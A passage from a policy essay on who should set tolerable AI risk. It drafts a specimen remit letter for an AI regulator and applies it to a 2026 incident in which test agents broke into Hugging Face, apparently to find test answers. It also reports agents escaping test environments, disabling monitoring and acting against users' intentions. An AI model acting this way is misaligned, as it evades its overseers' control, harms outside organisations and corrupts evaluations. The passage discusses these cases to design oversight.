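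The Act does not set an acceptable level of risk or ask the agency to set one. Auditors propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods when they apply, and they also have to decide how much danger is too much, because they cannot pass or fail a model otherwise. A developer can avoid this judgment altogether, because the Act does not require anyone to hire an auditor before releasing a model. If someone later sues over harm caused by the model, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

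Earlier versions of the bill were more ambitious. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes a January version that would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, and names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source. A later analysis by the California State Assembly shows that the bill would also have covered audits against an "advanced safety standard". The final Act has neither the commission nor that kind of audit. Elected politicians could have given such a commission a goal, and the commission could have turned it into a standard for auditors.

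Jerry McNerney, the senator who wrote the bill, said that California was "taking the lead on assessing AI's safety risks", according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The Act may well produce better estimates of danger, but it does not set a limit on how much is acceptable. Legislators will receive a yearly report from each auditor on its standards and methods, and they could use those reports to set one later.

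### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary action. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI security, which asks federal agencies to work with companies on protecting information systems from outside threats, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI.)

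The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) sets out the four layers of control in the accord:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
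4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole process.

The accord looks a little like New Zealand's policy targets agreement, because an elected President signed it alongside the people who must deliver it. But the agreement Caygill and Brash signed set a numerical target, and none of these four layers contains one. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the principle behind the accord, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for the companies as an instruction to police themselves.

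Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a developer designs a filter to block 90 per cent of requests for help with a chemical weapon, an auditor who finds that it does so can report that the control works. The auditor's job does not include judging whether the other 10 per cent is acceptable.

The companies also choose the means. They plan to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practice. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

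Officials and the companies added some deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and their board committees will aim to meet by the same date to review compliance. These dates make the accord easier to monitor, but the auditors could start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and those standards will be the companies' own.

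The accord could still have legal effects. Arnold & Porter warn that a company that breaks its public commitments could face action for unfair or deceptive practices, or for misleading investors if the breach is serious enough. Courts might also start treating the four layers as the normal standard of care, even for companies that didn't sign. As with SB 53, however, the law would hold a company to its own promises without deciding whether they were strict enough.

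| Arrangement | Who sets the acceptable level of risk | Who chooses the tests and safeguards | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' frameworks | The developer | The developer | Mostly the developer |
| EU code of practice | The developer proposes criteria and justifies them | The developer | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Legislators define the harm; the developer decides how likely it may be | The developer | The state, against the developer's own framework |
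| California's SB 813 | Nobody in public office; in practice the developer or the auditor | The developer chooses safeguards; the auditor chooses metrics and methods | A private auditor, if the developer hires one |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer, with standards that the companies agree on together | An auditor hired by the developer, and a committee of its board |

### What a remit letter would change

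A remit letter would move the choice in the table's second column from the developer to a minister. The minister would state which harms matter and how likely each is allowed to be, and would defend that choice in parliament. Specialists at a regulator would still choose the tests, and developers would still design most of the safeguards. A developer that wanted to raise its capability threshold would then have to show that the risk stayed within the minister's limit.

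The limit could also cover the industry as a whole. None of the ten developers in the earlier example was responsible for the total risk, but if a minister had capped it at 1.5 per cent a year, the regulator would have had a reason to act at the sixth release.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, is poorly suited to receive a remit letter. Ministers created it in 2023 inside a government department, without an Act of Parliament, so it has no statutory goal for a letter to interpret. It also lacks a regulator's power to stop a company from releasing a model. If a minister wrote to it about how much risk the government will accept, developers would not have to do anything differently.

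### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a system with much the same division of labour. In their "regulatory markets", a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each company must buy regulation from one of these regulators, which compete to find better or cheaper methods. For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. One regulator might inspect the software while another monitors the cars on the road, and each would keep its licence only if its clients' cars stayed within the limit.

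A remit letter also leaves the choice of methods to specialists, but only to those in a single public body. A market of private regulators could try several methods at once, which is useful when nobody knows the best way to test an AI model. Judging regulators by their results works less well when disasters are rare. The government can count car accidents to see which private regulator is failing, but a lax regulator of frontier AI might have a clean record for years, as could a lax financial stability committee.

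SB 813 borrows the idea of recognised private specialists but omits two other parts of Hadfield and Clark's design, the outcome set by government and the duty to buy the specialists' services. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) criticises a version in which the government sets safety goals and companies volunteer for verification in return for a better reputation or some legal protection. He accepts that, in simulations, verification seems to push companies towards dealing with the underlying problems. But he objects that the verifiers would depend on fees from the firms they assess, as credit-rating agencies do. He also argues that they would need access to secret systems and the power to compel disclosure, so the state would be reorganising its oversight rather than replacing it.

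Supporters can partly answer the point about payment. SB 813 bars auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result, and the agency can revoke an auditor's designation if conflicts of interest impair its independence. These rules prevent the crudest kind of bribe, but a developer can still ask three auditors about their methods and hire the most lenient, which then has a strong incentive to stay lenient.

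A better answer is to stop the company from choosing its auditor. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully than those the factories hired in the usual way, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Rechecking would be harder for AI, because the danger of a model is much harder to measure than pollution, but random assignment and central payment would work the same way.

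Stout's more fundamental objection is that the verifiers examine whole models, while he thinks the risk comes from particular capabilities and the people who can use them. He would prefer clear rules against specific kinds of misuse, perhaps with identity checks on customers who want the most sensitive capabilities. He also worries that a few licensed verifiers would slow the spread of AI tools for defence. This is a good argument about how to reduce risk, and a regulator with a remit letter could adopt his methods. But the regulator would still have to know how much misuse is too much before it could decide which customers to check and how thoroughly.

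### Who should set the tolerance

The best argument for leaving the decision with developers is that they know their systems. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for example, is a whole generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A minister's office would have struggled to write that. Developers also see new capabilities first and can revise a threshold within weeks. But knowing how a model behaves doesn't settle how much danger other people should accept, and a release that earns the developer revenue may harm people who never used the model.

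OpenAI accepts the principle that developers shouldn't decide alone. When Trump signed the June order, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that safety frameworks should be "developed through democratic institutions, informed by technical expertise", as Fortune (2026) reported. Accepting this principle is easy while those institutions require very little of developers.

Expert regulators have a subtler argument, that setting a tolerance for risk can't be separated from measuring the risk. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and often give a very wide range. Suppose a minister sets a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, and specialists put a model's risk somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. The model passes if they use the middle of the range and fails if they use the top, so their choice of estimate matters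 more than the minister's limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, so two competent teams may not agree on the range.

This is the strongest objection to a remit letter for AI, because ministers could appear to set the goal while officials really set it. But it doesn't follow that officials should set it alone. A minister can also choose whether to act on the middle estimate or the worst plausible one, because that is a choice about caution. In the standard risk management process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses any particular risk. If it waited for the results, it could choose criteria that the product already meets.

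The case for letting elected governments decide is that accepting a risk on other people's behalf is a value judgement, and voters can remove a government that judges badly. Tucker makes this argument about financial crises, and it is stronger for AI because the harm could be irreversible and few of the people at risk deal with the developer. A government can also weigh the benefits of AI to patients or workers against the danger, which a company with a product to sell can't do impartially.

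Governments have not used this authority well. The countries that promised thresholds in Seoul missed their deadline, and the American accord leaves the choice to the companies. Some leaders may also prefer a high tolerance. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said at the signing, and a government that sees AI as a race with China has a reason to accept more risk than its citizens would. A published tolerance would at least make that decision visible. At present a government can accept a great deal of risk by leaving the decision to companies, without anyone having to defend the result.

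A citizens' panel could help decide how much AI risk to accept. Its members, chosen by lot, would hear evidence from specialists over several weekends and then recommend a level. They would not be selling AI products or running for office. Ireland used a citizens' assembly in 2016 and 2017 to consider its constitutional ban on abortion, which its politicians had avoided for years, and the government held a referendum on changing the ban in 2018. The question of how much risk of an AI disaster to tolerate is similar, since it involves values and politicians gain little by raising it.

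A panel is better as an adviser than as the final authority, because voters cannot remove its members and its answer may depend on who briefs it. People may accept "one disaster in 1,000 years" and reject "a 5 per cent chance in your child's first 50 years", although the two describe almost the same risk. The organisers would have to present both. The minister could then accept the panel's figure, or choose another and publish the reasons, as the Financial Policy Committee must when it declines a Chancellor's recommendation.

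## Drafting a remit letter for an AI safety regulator

A remit letter for AI has to be addressed to a regulator with legal powers, so the specimen letter below is set in an imagined country whose parliament has created one. A board of specialists runs the regulator, and no company there may train or use the most capable AI models without a licence from the regulator. The technology minister writes to the board's chair once a year. The numbers in the letter are illustrative and were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A real minister would need advice before setting them.

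The minister could negotiate an agreement with the chair instead, as New Zealand's finance ministers did with their Governors. Negotiating would help because nobody yet knows what limits are achievable, but a chair cannot promise results when the board decides by vote. The specimen letter keeps some of the benefit of negotiation by having the regulator publish its advice before the minister writes.

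### The objective

> Clause 1. The Act requires you to protect the public from severe harm caused by advanced AI models. I take this to include harm that people cause with a model's help, and harm that a model causes by acting outside its developer's instructions. Your duty covers a model from the start of training, even if the developer never releases it.

The last sentence matters because a model can do damage before it is released. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. At least one of the models involved was unreleased. According to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, the United States has no federal requirement to report on internal models or incidents.

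The regulator can keep its own list of specific harms, such as biological weapons and attacks on power grids, and update it without waiting for the minister. Some drafters would prefer to put the list in the remit letter. Developers would then know exactly what to test for, and a court could easily tell whether the regulator had exceeded its powers. But a list written in 2024 might well have left out a group of AI agents breaking into another company to find the answers to the test they were taking.

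### How much risk to tolerate

> Clause 2. Taking together all the models you license, the chance of each event below should stay within its limit. (All figures are illustrative.)

| Event | Definition | Highest tolerated chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | At least 1,000 deaths or £100 billion of damage | 1 in 10,000 |
| Major accident | At least 10 deaths or £1 billion of damage, but less than a catastrophe | 1 in 100 |

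Civil aviation already limits how often failures may happen, with a different limit for each level of severity. A minor failure, such as one that causes passengers some discomfort, may happen once in 1,000 flight hours, according to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025). A failure that prevents safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts this to once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane, and notes that the American aviation regulator sets the limit, not the manufacturers.

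The same paper suggests that AI developers eventually express their risk tolerance as a single number, the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. The regulator could then compare the value of a filter against biological weapons with that of one against cyber attacks. In the specimen, both limits average 0.1 deaths a year at the bottom of their bands. But a 1 in 10 million chance of a million deaths also averages 0.1, and many voters would consider that much worse. Separate limits let a minister be stricter about the largest disasters. A minister worried about human extinction should add a third row, because the specimen's top band has no upper end.

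The minister could also set a relative limit. Ziosi and colleagues explain that European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. This approach is attractive for AI because comparing two models is easier than estimating the absolute risk from either. But AI developers use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and a competitor's model. If each developer chooses its own, the total risk can rise without anyone exceeding a limit.

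Clause 2 uses "should" because the risk estimates will be poor. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using a limit on risk to inform decisions about dangerous capabilities, but not as their sole basis, partly because a strict rule would reward artificially low estimates. Under the specimen letter, the regulator has to explain a breach publicly, but a disputed calculation does not automatically shut down a model.

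A minister may choose a lax figure. If the limit for a catastrophe were 1 in 100 a year, the chance of at least one in the next 50 years could be as high as 39 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent at the specimen's limit. But ministers already accept risks of unknown size. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that because society has not accepted a level of tolerable risk, promoters of AI have been able to use the logic of an arms race instead and lower safety thresholds. A published figure gives the opposition something definite to attack. Parliament could also write a ceiling into the Act, say 1 in 1,000 a year, that no minister may exceed, though neither safeguard helps if most of parliament wants a lax limit.

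### What ten quiet years prove

Nobody can check the limit for a catastrophe by waiting to see what happens. Suppose the country goes ten years without one, and call the true yearly probability p. The chance of ten quiet years is (1 − p)¹⁰. To find the values of p that this record excludes at 95 per cent confidence, set the chance equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten years without a catastrophe rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only yearly probabilities above about 26 per cent. Ruling out a yearly probability above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

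Nothing like a price index exists for AI catastrophes, which is the obvious objection to a remit for AI. The regulator therefore needs surrogate measures, as nuclear engineers do.

> Clause 3. You will choose testable measures as proxies for the limits in clause 2. Where the evidence is uncertain, you will use a risk estimate that your specialists think has at most a 1 in 20 chance (an illustrative figure) of being too low. You will publish how you derived each measure, with a list of the value judgements you made, and have an outside reviewer check the derivation.

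Suppose the regulator reserves half of the catastrophe limit, or 1 in 20,000 a year, for catastrophes caused by people who make weapons with a model's help. Its specialists estimate 50 serious attempts a year to get such help, and that if the model's safeguards failed, 1 attempt in 1,000 would end in a catastrophe. The safeguards may then fail in no more than 1 attempt in 1,000, because 50 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000.

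Testers can check this failure rate. About 3,000 realistic attempts without a single failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000. But the calculation also depends on the specialists' other two estimates. If 1 attempt in 100, rather than 1 in 1,000, would lead to a catastrophe, the real risk is ten times higher than the regulator thinks, and more testing of the safeguards would not reveal the mistake. Real attackers may also try things that the testers didn't.

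In this way, experts can take back the value choice that the minister was supposed to make. If their best guess is 1 in 1,000 but they think 1 in 100 is possible, a cautious regulator would assume 1 in 100, allow only one safeguard failure in 10,000 and need about 30,000 test attempts. A less cautious one would ask for 3,000. The minister's limit is the same in both cases, but the developer's costs and the public's protection are very different. Clause 3 therefore makes the minister set the level of caution. The experts still decide what is possible and how to divide the limit between different dangers.

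An outside reviewer is a better check on the regulator's surrogate measures than having ministers choose them, provided the regulator neither picks the reviewer nor controls the reviewer's fee. If ministers chose the measures, an elected person would control the rules developers have to meet. But a minister who could rewrite a test would face heavy lobbying whenever a large developer was about to fail it, and the measures will need frequent technical changes.

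### Counting lesser incidents

> Clause 4. You will count each incident in which an AI model gains access without permission to a computer system that belongs to neither the model's developer nor its user. Actions that share a cause and affect one organisation count as one incident, even if they happen during a test. I expect about two incidents a year (an illustrative figure).

Minor incidents happen often enough to count, so they are the closest thing AI safety has to a price index. The total depends heavily on the counting rule. The July intrusion at Hugging Face counts as one incident under clause 4, although IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from it and that an investigation found about 700 agents had taken part.

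A broader class of incidents would produce more data, and a regulator would notice a change in the rate much sooner with dozens of incidents a year than with two. Covino and colleagues suggest asking AI companies how often an internal model went outside its authorised boundary, for instance by escaping a closed test environment, obtaining credentials nobody had issued to it or disabling its monitoring. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, documented 44 cases across several developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

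However, a developer has to find and report most incidents in the broader class itself, while an intrusion into another organisation has a victim who may raise the alarm. The specimen uses the narrow class for its public count. The regulator could also require developers, as a licence condition, to log the broader class and let it inspect the logs.

The minister then has to decide how many incidents should trigger an explanation. If incidents are independent and happen at a steady average rate of m a year, the chance of exactly k in one year follows the Poisson distribution:

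P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

With m = 2, the chances of zero, one, two, three and four incidents are 13.5, 27.1, 27.1, 18.0 and 9.0 per cent. These total 94.7 per cent, leaving about a 5 per cent chance of five or more. A threshold of five would give a false alarm in about one year in twenty. If the true rate doubled to four a year, the chance of five or more would be about 37 per cent, so the regulator would more likely than not miss the change in the first year.

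| Explanation due at | False alarms, if the rate is still 2 a year | Chance of catching a rise to 4 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more incidents | 14 per cent of years | 57 per cent |
| 5 or more incidents | 5 per cent of years | 37 per cent |
| 6 or more incidents | 2 per cent of years | 21 per cent |

No threshold does well at both avoiding false alarms and catching a doubling, because two incidents a year provide very little information. Adding up three years helps. A threshold of 11 incidents in three years would give a false alarm about 4 per cent of the time and catch a doubling that lasted all three years about 65 per cent of the time. But three years is a long time in AI, so the count can support the surrogate measures but not replace them. Real incidents also come in clusters, since one software flaw may let agents into several companies in a month, and this would make false alarms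 more common than in the table.

Under-reporting is a harder problem. According to IBTimes UK, California claims in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the company publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested the claim, and most of the 80 may not have been successful attacks. But if only a third of incidents reached the regulator, a true rate of six a year would look like two. If the regulator then got developers to report honestly, the rate would appear to triple under its supervision. The regulator should therefore punish concealment much more heavily than an honestly reported incident, and its letter to the minister should state how much of any increase came from better reporting.

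### Innovation as a secondary objective

> Clause 5. Subject to clauses 1 to 4, you will support the development and use of beneficial AI. If two sets of conditions would both keep the risk within my limits, you will choose the one that costs developers and users less. You may not license a model that exceeds the limits, even if somebody else has released a similar one.

Suppose one safety test takes two weeks and another takes ten. The regulator should use the shorter test if both would find the same dangers, but accept the delay of the longer one if only it would reveal that a model can disable its monitoring.

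A minister could argue for making innovation an equal objective because delay also kills people. If a medical model would save 50 lives a year, holding it back for six months would lead to 25 deaths, far more than the average of 0.1 deaths a year at the bottom of each band in clause 2. This argument is serious, but a minister who accepts it should loosen the limits openly or set a different one for medical models. Giving the regulator two equal objectives would leave it to decide how many accidental deaths to accept in exchange for the lives saved.

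The secondary objective also gives ministers a way to steer the regulator. John Healey used his 2026 letter to the Financial Policy Committee to ask for changes to its mortgage and capital rules. A technology minister could ask the AI regulator to speed up approvals for a favoured industry. The Act should forbid the letter from naming a company, a model, a test or a date for a licensing decision, and require the regulator to publish any message from a minister about a pending licence. Ministers could still telephone the regulator or appoint people who agree with them, so these rules would make steering riskier but wouldn't prevent it.

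### The instruments

> Clause 6. You decide which tests a model must pass, what conditions a licence carries and how much computing power a developer may use to train a model. I will not direct you on these decisions. Before you limit computing power across the whole industry, you will agree with me how Parliament will oversee the limit.

The final sentence is based on the Bank of England's remit. Reeves left the Monetary Policy Committee free to use unconventional tools in an emergency, but expected it to work with the government on how to govern the use of any that affected the allocation of credit. An industry-wide limit on computing power would be just as unusual and could cost companies billions of pounds.

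The rest of the letter would have little effect if the regulator lacked compulsory powers, so an advisory body like Britain's AI Security Institute could not carry it out. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, by oliritchie, describes possible measures ranging from better safeguards, through limits on who may use a model, to a ban on building some models.

Parliament could put the main limit into the statute instead. The campaign group ControlAI proposes requiring a licence to train any model that takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers could easily check whether a model would exceed a fixed legal threshold before training starts, and smaller developers could be sure they didn't need a licence. But developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. If the amount needed for a given ability halved every year, after about three years and four months a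 developer could train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power and escape the licence. A regulator could lower the threshold more quickly than parliament could amend the Act.

The argument for not letting ministers set interest rates applies only partly to AI. The argument is that a minister who promises low inflation will be tempted to break the promise once people have relied on it. A minister who has promised strict safety tests may face a similar temptation when a national company has spent billions on a model that is about to fail a test. If developers expect the minister to give in, they have less reason to spend money on safety. This supports keeping ministers out of decisions about individual licences.

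Licensing also differs from setting interest rates in ways that weaken the case. An interest rate applies to everybody, whereas a licence can decide the fate of one company, so developers need a hearing and a right of appeal. Licensing decisions are also harder to assess. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that delegation works because those who delegate can monitor their agent, assess its performance and take the power back. The paper is about giving authority to AI systems, but the same conditions should apply to human specialists. Ministers could easily take power back from the specimen's regulator, but they would struggle to assess its performance after a few quiet years, whereas a central bank's mistakes usually show up in prices within that time.

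The regulator may struggle to monitor AI without AI's help. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught one.

The time-inconsistency argument therefore justifies more independence over individual licences than over the surrogate measures, so clause 3 adds an outside reviewer. A country could go further and let the minister decide on licences after publishing the regulator's advice. An elected minister would then answer for decisions that might endanger thousands of people. But developers would lobby the minister over every licence, and the minister would again be tempted to give in.

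### Explanations and replies

> Clause 7. Write to me publicly if any of the following happens:
>
> - a catastrophe or a major accident;
> - five incidents under clause 4 within 12 months, or 11 within three years;
> - a licensed model's failure on one of your surrogate measures.
>
> Send a first account within 14 days and a full one within 90. Explain what happened, what the developer knew and when, whether your estimate of the risk has changed, what you have done about it, and what this has cost in delayed or abandoned uses of AI. I will reply between 14 and 28 days after your full account and say whether I accept your judgement. These thresholds do not define an acceptable range. You will also report to me every year, even if none of these events has occurred. (All figures are illustrative.)

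The letter sets deadlines because developers otherwise set their own. On 24 July, OpenAI (2026) promised to publish a technical report on the intrusion after a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted the same day that the company had given no timeline. OpenAI published the report 33 days later, on 26 August. That was reasonably quick, but the company chose both the date and the contents.

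The specimen asks for both a yearly report and a report whenever a threshold is crossed, because each makes up for a weakness in the other. The minister could rely on the yearly report alone, as the Chancellor does with the Financial Policy Committee, and the regulator would then have no threshold to game and no false alarms to explain. But if five intrusions happened in January, the public might wait almost a year for an account of them.

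Unlike the Chancellor, the minister has to wait at least 14 days before replying, so that a parliamentary committee can question the regulator's chair and outside researchers can look for errors in the account.

### Reopening the letter

> Clause 8. Notify me within seven days if a model can do something that your surrogate measures assumed no model could do, or if the number of AI agents in use has doubled since my last letter. I will confirm or change this letter within 30 days of your notice. Until I do, the present limits apply, and you will not license any wider use of the model concerned. The cost of meeting a limit is not a reason to reopen it. (All figures are illustrative.)

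Caygill and Brash used the same 30-day period in 1990 for events such as tax changes and natural disasters. For AI, the most likely such event is a jump in what the models can do. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July intrusion, expected "extremely rapid advances in capabilities over the next six months", Mother Jones reports. If she is right, a yearly letter could be badly out of date before the minister replaced it.

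Most advances would not require a new letter, however. A country's willingness to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe doesn't depend on how capable the models are. When models improve, the regulator has to replace its surrogate measures, and clause 3 lets it do so without the minister's permission. The minister is needed only when an advance raises a new question of values. For example, if the number of agents in use grew tenfold and each was as safe as before, the expected number of incidents would rise from two a year to 20. Some people would accept this in exchange for a useful technology, while others would want each agent to become ten times safer, and an elected minister should decide between these views.

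Issuing letters that cover shorter periods would be another way to keep up. A letter replaced every three months would rarely be far out of date, but the minister would have four chances a year to loosen the limits, and developers would find it harder to plan. Ziosi and colleagues list the timing of such revisions as an open problem, because an organisation may not know enough to set its objectives at the start and may later learn things that call them into question.

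Even 30 days is far too long once an AI system is out of control. California's complaint alleges that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during training on 20 September. According to IBTimes UK, the company detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people stepped in. The regulator would have to address this danger through a licence condition, such as requiring training to stop automatically when a monitor detects an escape.

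### Advice, publication and the confidential annex

> Clause 9. At least 90 days before I renew this letter, you will publish your advice on what limits are achievable and what they would cost. I will consult the public for 60 days, lay the letter before Parliament and copy it to the committees responsible for technology and security. A confidential annex may contain test questions and weaknesses that nobody has yet repaired. It may not contain a limit, an exception or an instruction to you. (All figures are illustrative.)

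If clause 8 reopens the letter between renewals, there is no time for a 60-day consultation, so the minister should publish the regulator's notice at once and consult afterwards. The change should lapse at the next renewal unless the minister confirms it.

The July intrusion shows why test questions need protection. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents broke in to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. If the regulator published its questions and answers, developers could train a model to pass without making it safer. The case for keeping unrepaired weaknesses secret is even clearer. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the flaws that let the agents in, but only after the company had fixed them.

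A minister could use the annex to hide a softer target, so campaigners for open government might want to abolish it. The ban on limits and exceptions addresses this risk, and a parliamentary committee with security clearance could read the annex to check that the minister had complied. The regulator would need to remove material from the annex once it was no longer dangerous to publish, or the annex would keep growing.

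### The letter applied to the Hugging Face intrusion

To see how the letter would have worked in July 2026, suppose the imagined regulator had licensed OpenAI and the other large developers, and its licence conditions required them to report an incident within three days.

| Date | What happened | What the regulator could have done |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI noticed irregular activity; agents hijacked a German website | Counted the website as one incident, if it learned of it |
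| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Counted one more incident |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible | Ordered every licensed developer to search its records |
| 18 or 19 July | OpenAI found evidence that its models had escaped | Received OpenAI's report by 22 July at the latest |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | Started its own investigation |

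The reporting deadline would have made little difference, because OpenAI went public within about three days of finding the evidence. An order on 16 July to search the records might have saved two or three days. The regulator could have gained much more time in May, but only if OpenAI had understood what it was seeing. According to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express, agents hacked through multiple systems for two months without anyone realising.

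The intrusion was not a catastrophe or a major accident under clause 2. Nobody died, and Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. On its own, the intrusion wouldn't have triggered a letter under clause 4, because the threshold is five incidents. But Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI was later linked to the German website and that agents from Anthropic and Meta had gained access to several outside organisations. Counting the intrusion and the German website, three more incidents would have met the threshold if all five fell within 12 months, so the regulator would probably have had to write a letter.

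Jonathan Snow, a California emergency official, told a hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the state's existing law. According to Mission Local, the law covers a limited set of incidents that happen outside an evaluation. The intrusion began during an evaluation, which is why clause 4 includes tests.

OpenAI would have explained the facts to the regulator, which would have decided what to investigate and explained its own judgement to the minister. In the actual case, Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the outside researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been. The regulator could not have accepted those terms, because clause 7 would have required it to explain what OpenAI knew and when. METR itself wants independent researchers to lead or review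 such investigations, with permission to run the models and study their training data, according to The Decoder.

The regulator would have had to say whether its estimate of the risk had changed, but a single intrusion doesn't show whether the chance of a catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000. Cotra wrote that, compared with earlier incidents, this one felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Another specialist could point to the limited damage and reach a much lower estimate. Clause 3 requires the regulator to lean towards the higher estimate when it is uncertain, but doesn't specify how much weight to give each specialist.

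The letter also doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have run the test. The company had reduced safeguards to find out what the models could do, and a test with full safeguards would have revealed less. The regulator would have to weigh what the test could reveal against the danger of an escape. It might allow the test only on computers with no physical connection to the internet.

Neither the minister nor the regulator would decide who should pay for the damage. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had failed to secure and monitor its tests. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A court could use the regulator's account as evidence in such a case, but if courts did so routinely, developers might tell the regulator as little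 as possible.

### Who could sign for an international body

A national remit letter can't control the risk from other countries' models. Suppose 20 countries each licensed models that together had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The total across all 20 would be about 1 in 500 per year, and a catastrophe that crossed borders could harm people in every one of them. An international body could set one limit for the total, but no minister answers to all the people that body would protect.

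The member countries could vote on the limit. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote of its council, and a country that can't follow one has to notify the agency, which informs the other countries. For AI, a majority vote would put some citizens under a limit that their own government had opposed, chosen by ministers they could not vote out. If the vote had to be unanimous, the country most willing to take risks could block any stricter limit.

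The few countries that are home to the leading developers control most of the danger, and they could agree on a letter more easily than a larger group could. But people elsewhere would bear much of the risk without having a say in it. The experts at an international body could instead set the limit themselves, as the European Central Bank's experts did for inflation. No signatory would then be needed, but elected governments would no longer set the goal, which is the main purpose of a remit letter.

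Companies could also sign. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three state legislators, from California, New York and Illinois, called on the leading AI companies to set up an industry-wide safety pact. The companies already work across borders and could probably agree faster than governments. But they would be deciding how much danger other people should accept, as they mostly do now.

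Parallel letters are a more practical arrangement. Each minister would send the same limits and definition of an incident to their own country's regulator, and would defend them in their own parliament. The governments would first negotiate each country's share of the total. The international body would count incidents across all the countries and check that no regulator had chosen an easier surrogate measure than the others. A new government could still withdraw, but it would have to publish a different letter to do so.

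Developers might move to a country that hadn't signed. The signatories could bar their own businesses from using models from unlicensed developers, but this would work well only if the signatories included most of the large markets. They would also have to agree on who may inspect a developer's computers, and a government that regards its AI industry as a military asset is unlikely to let foreign inspectors in. A shared count of incidents would be easier to start with, because victims and developers can report an intrusion without revealing how a model works.
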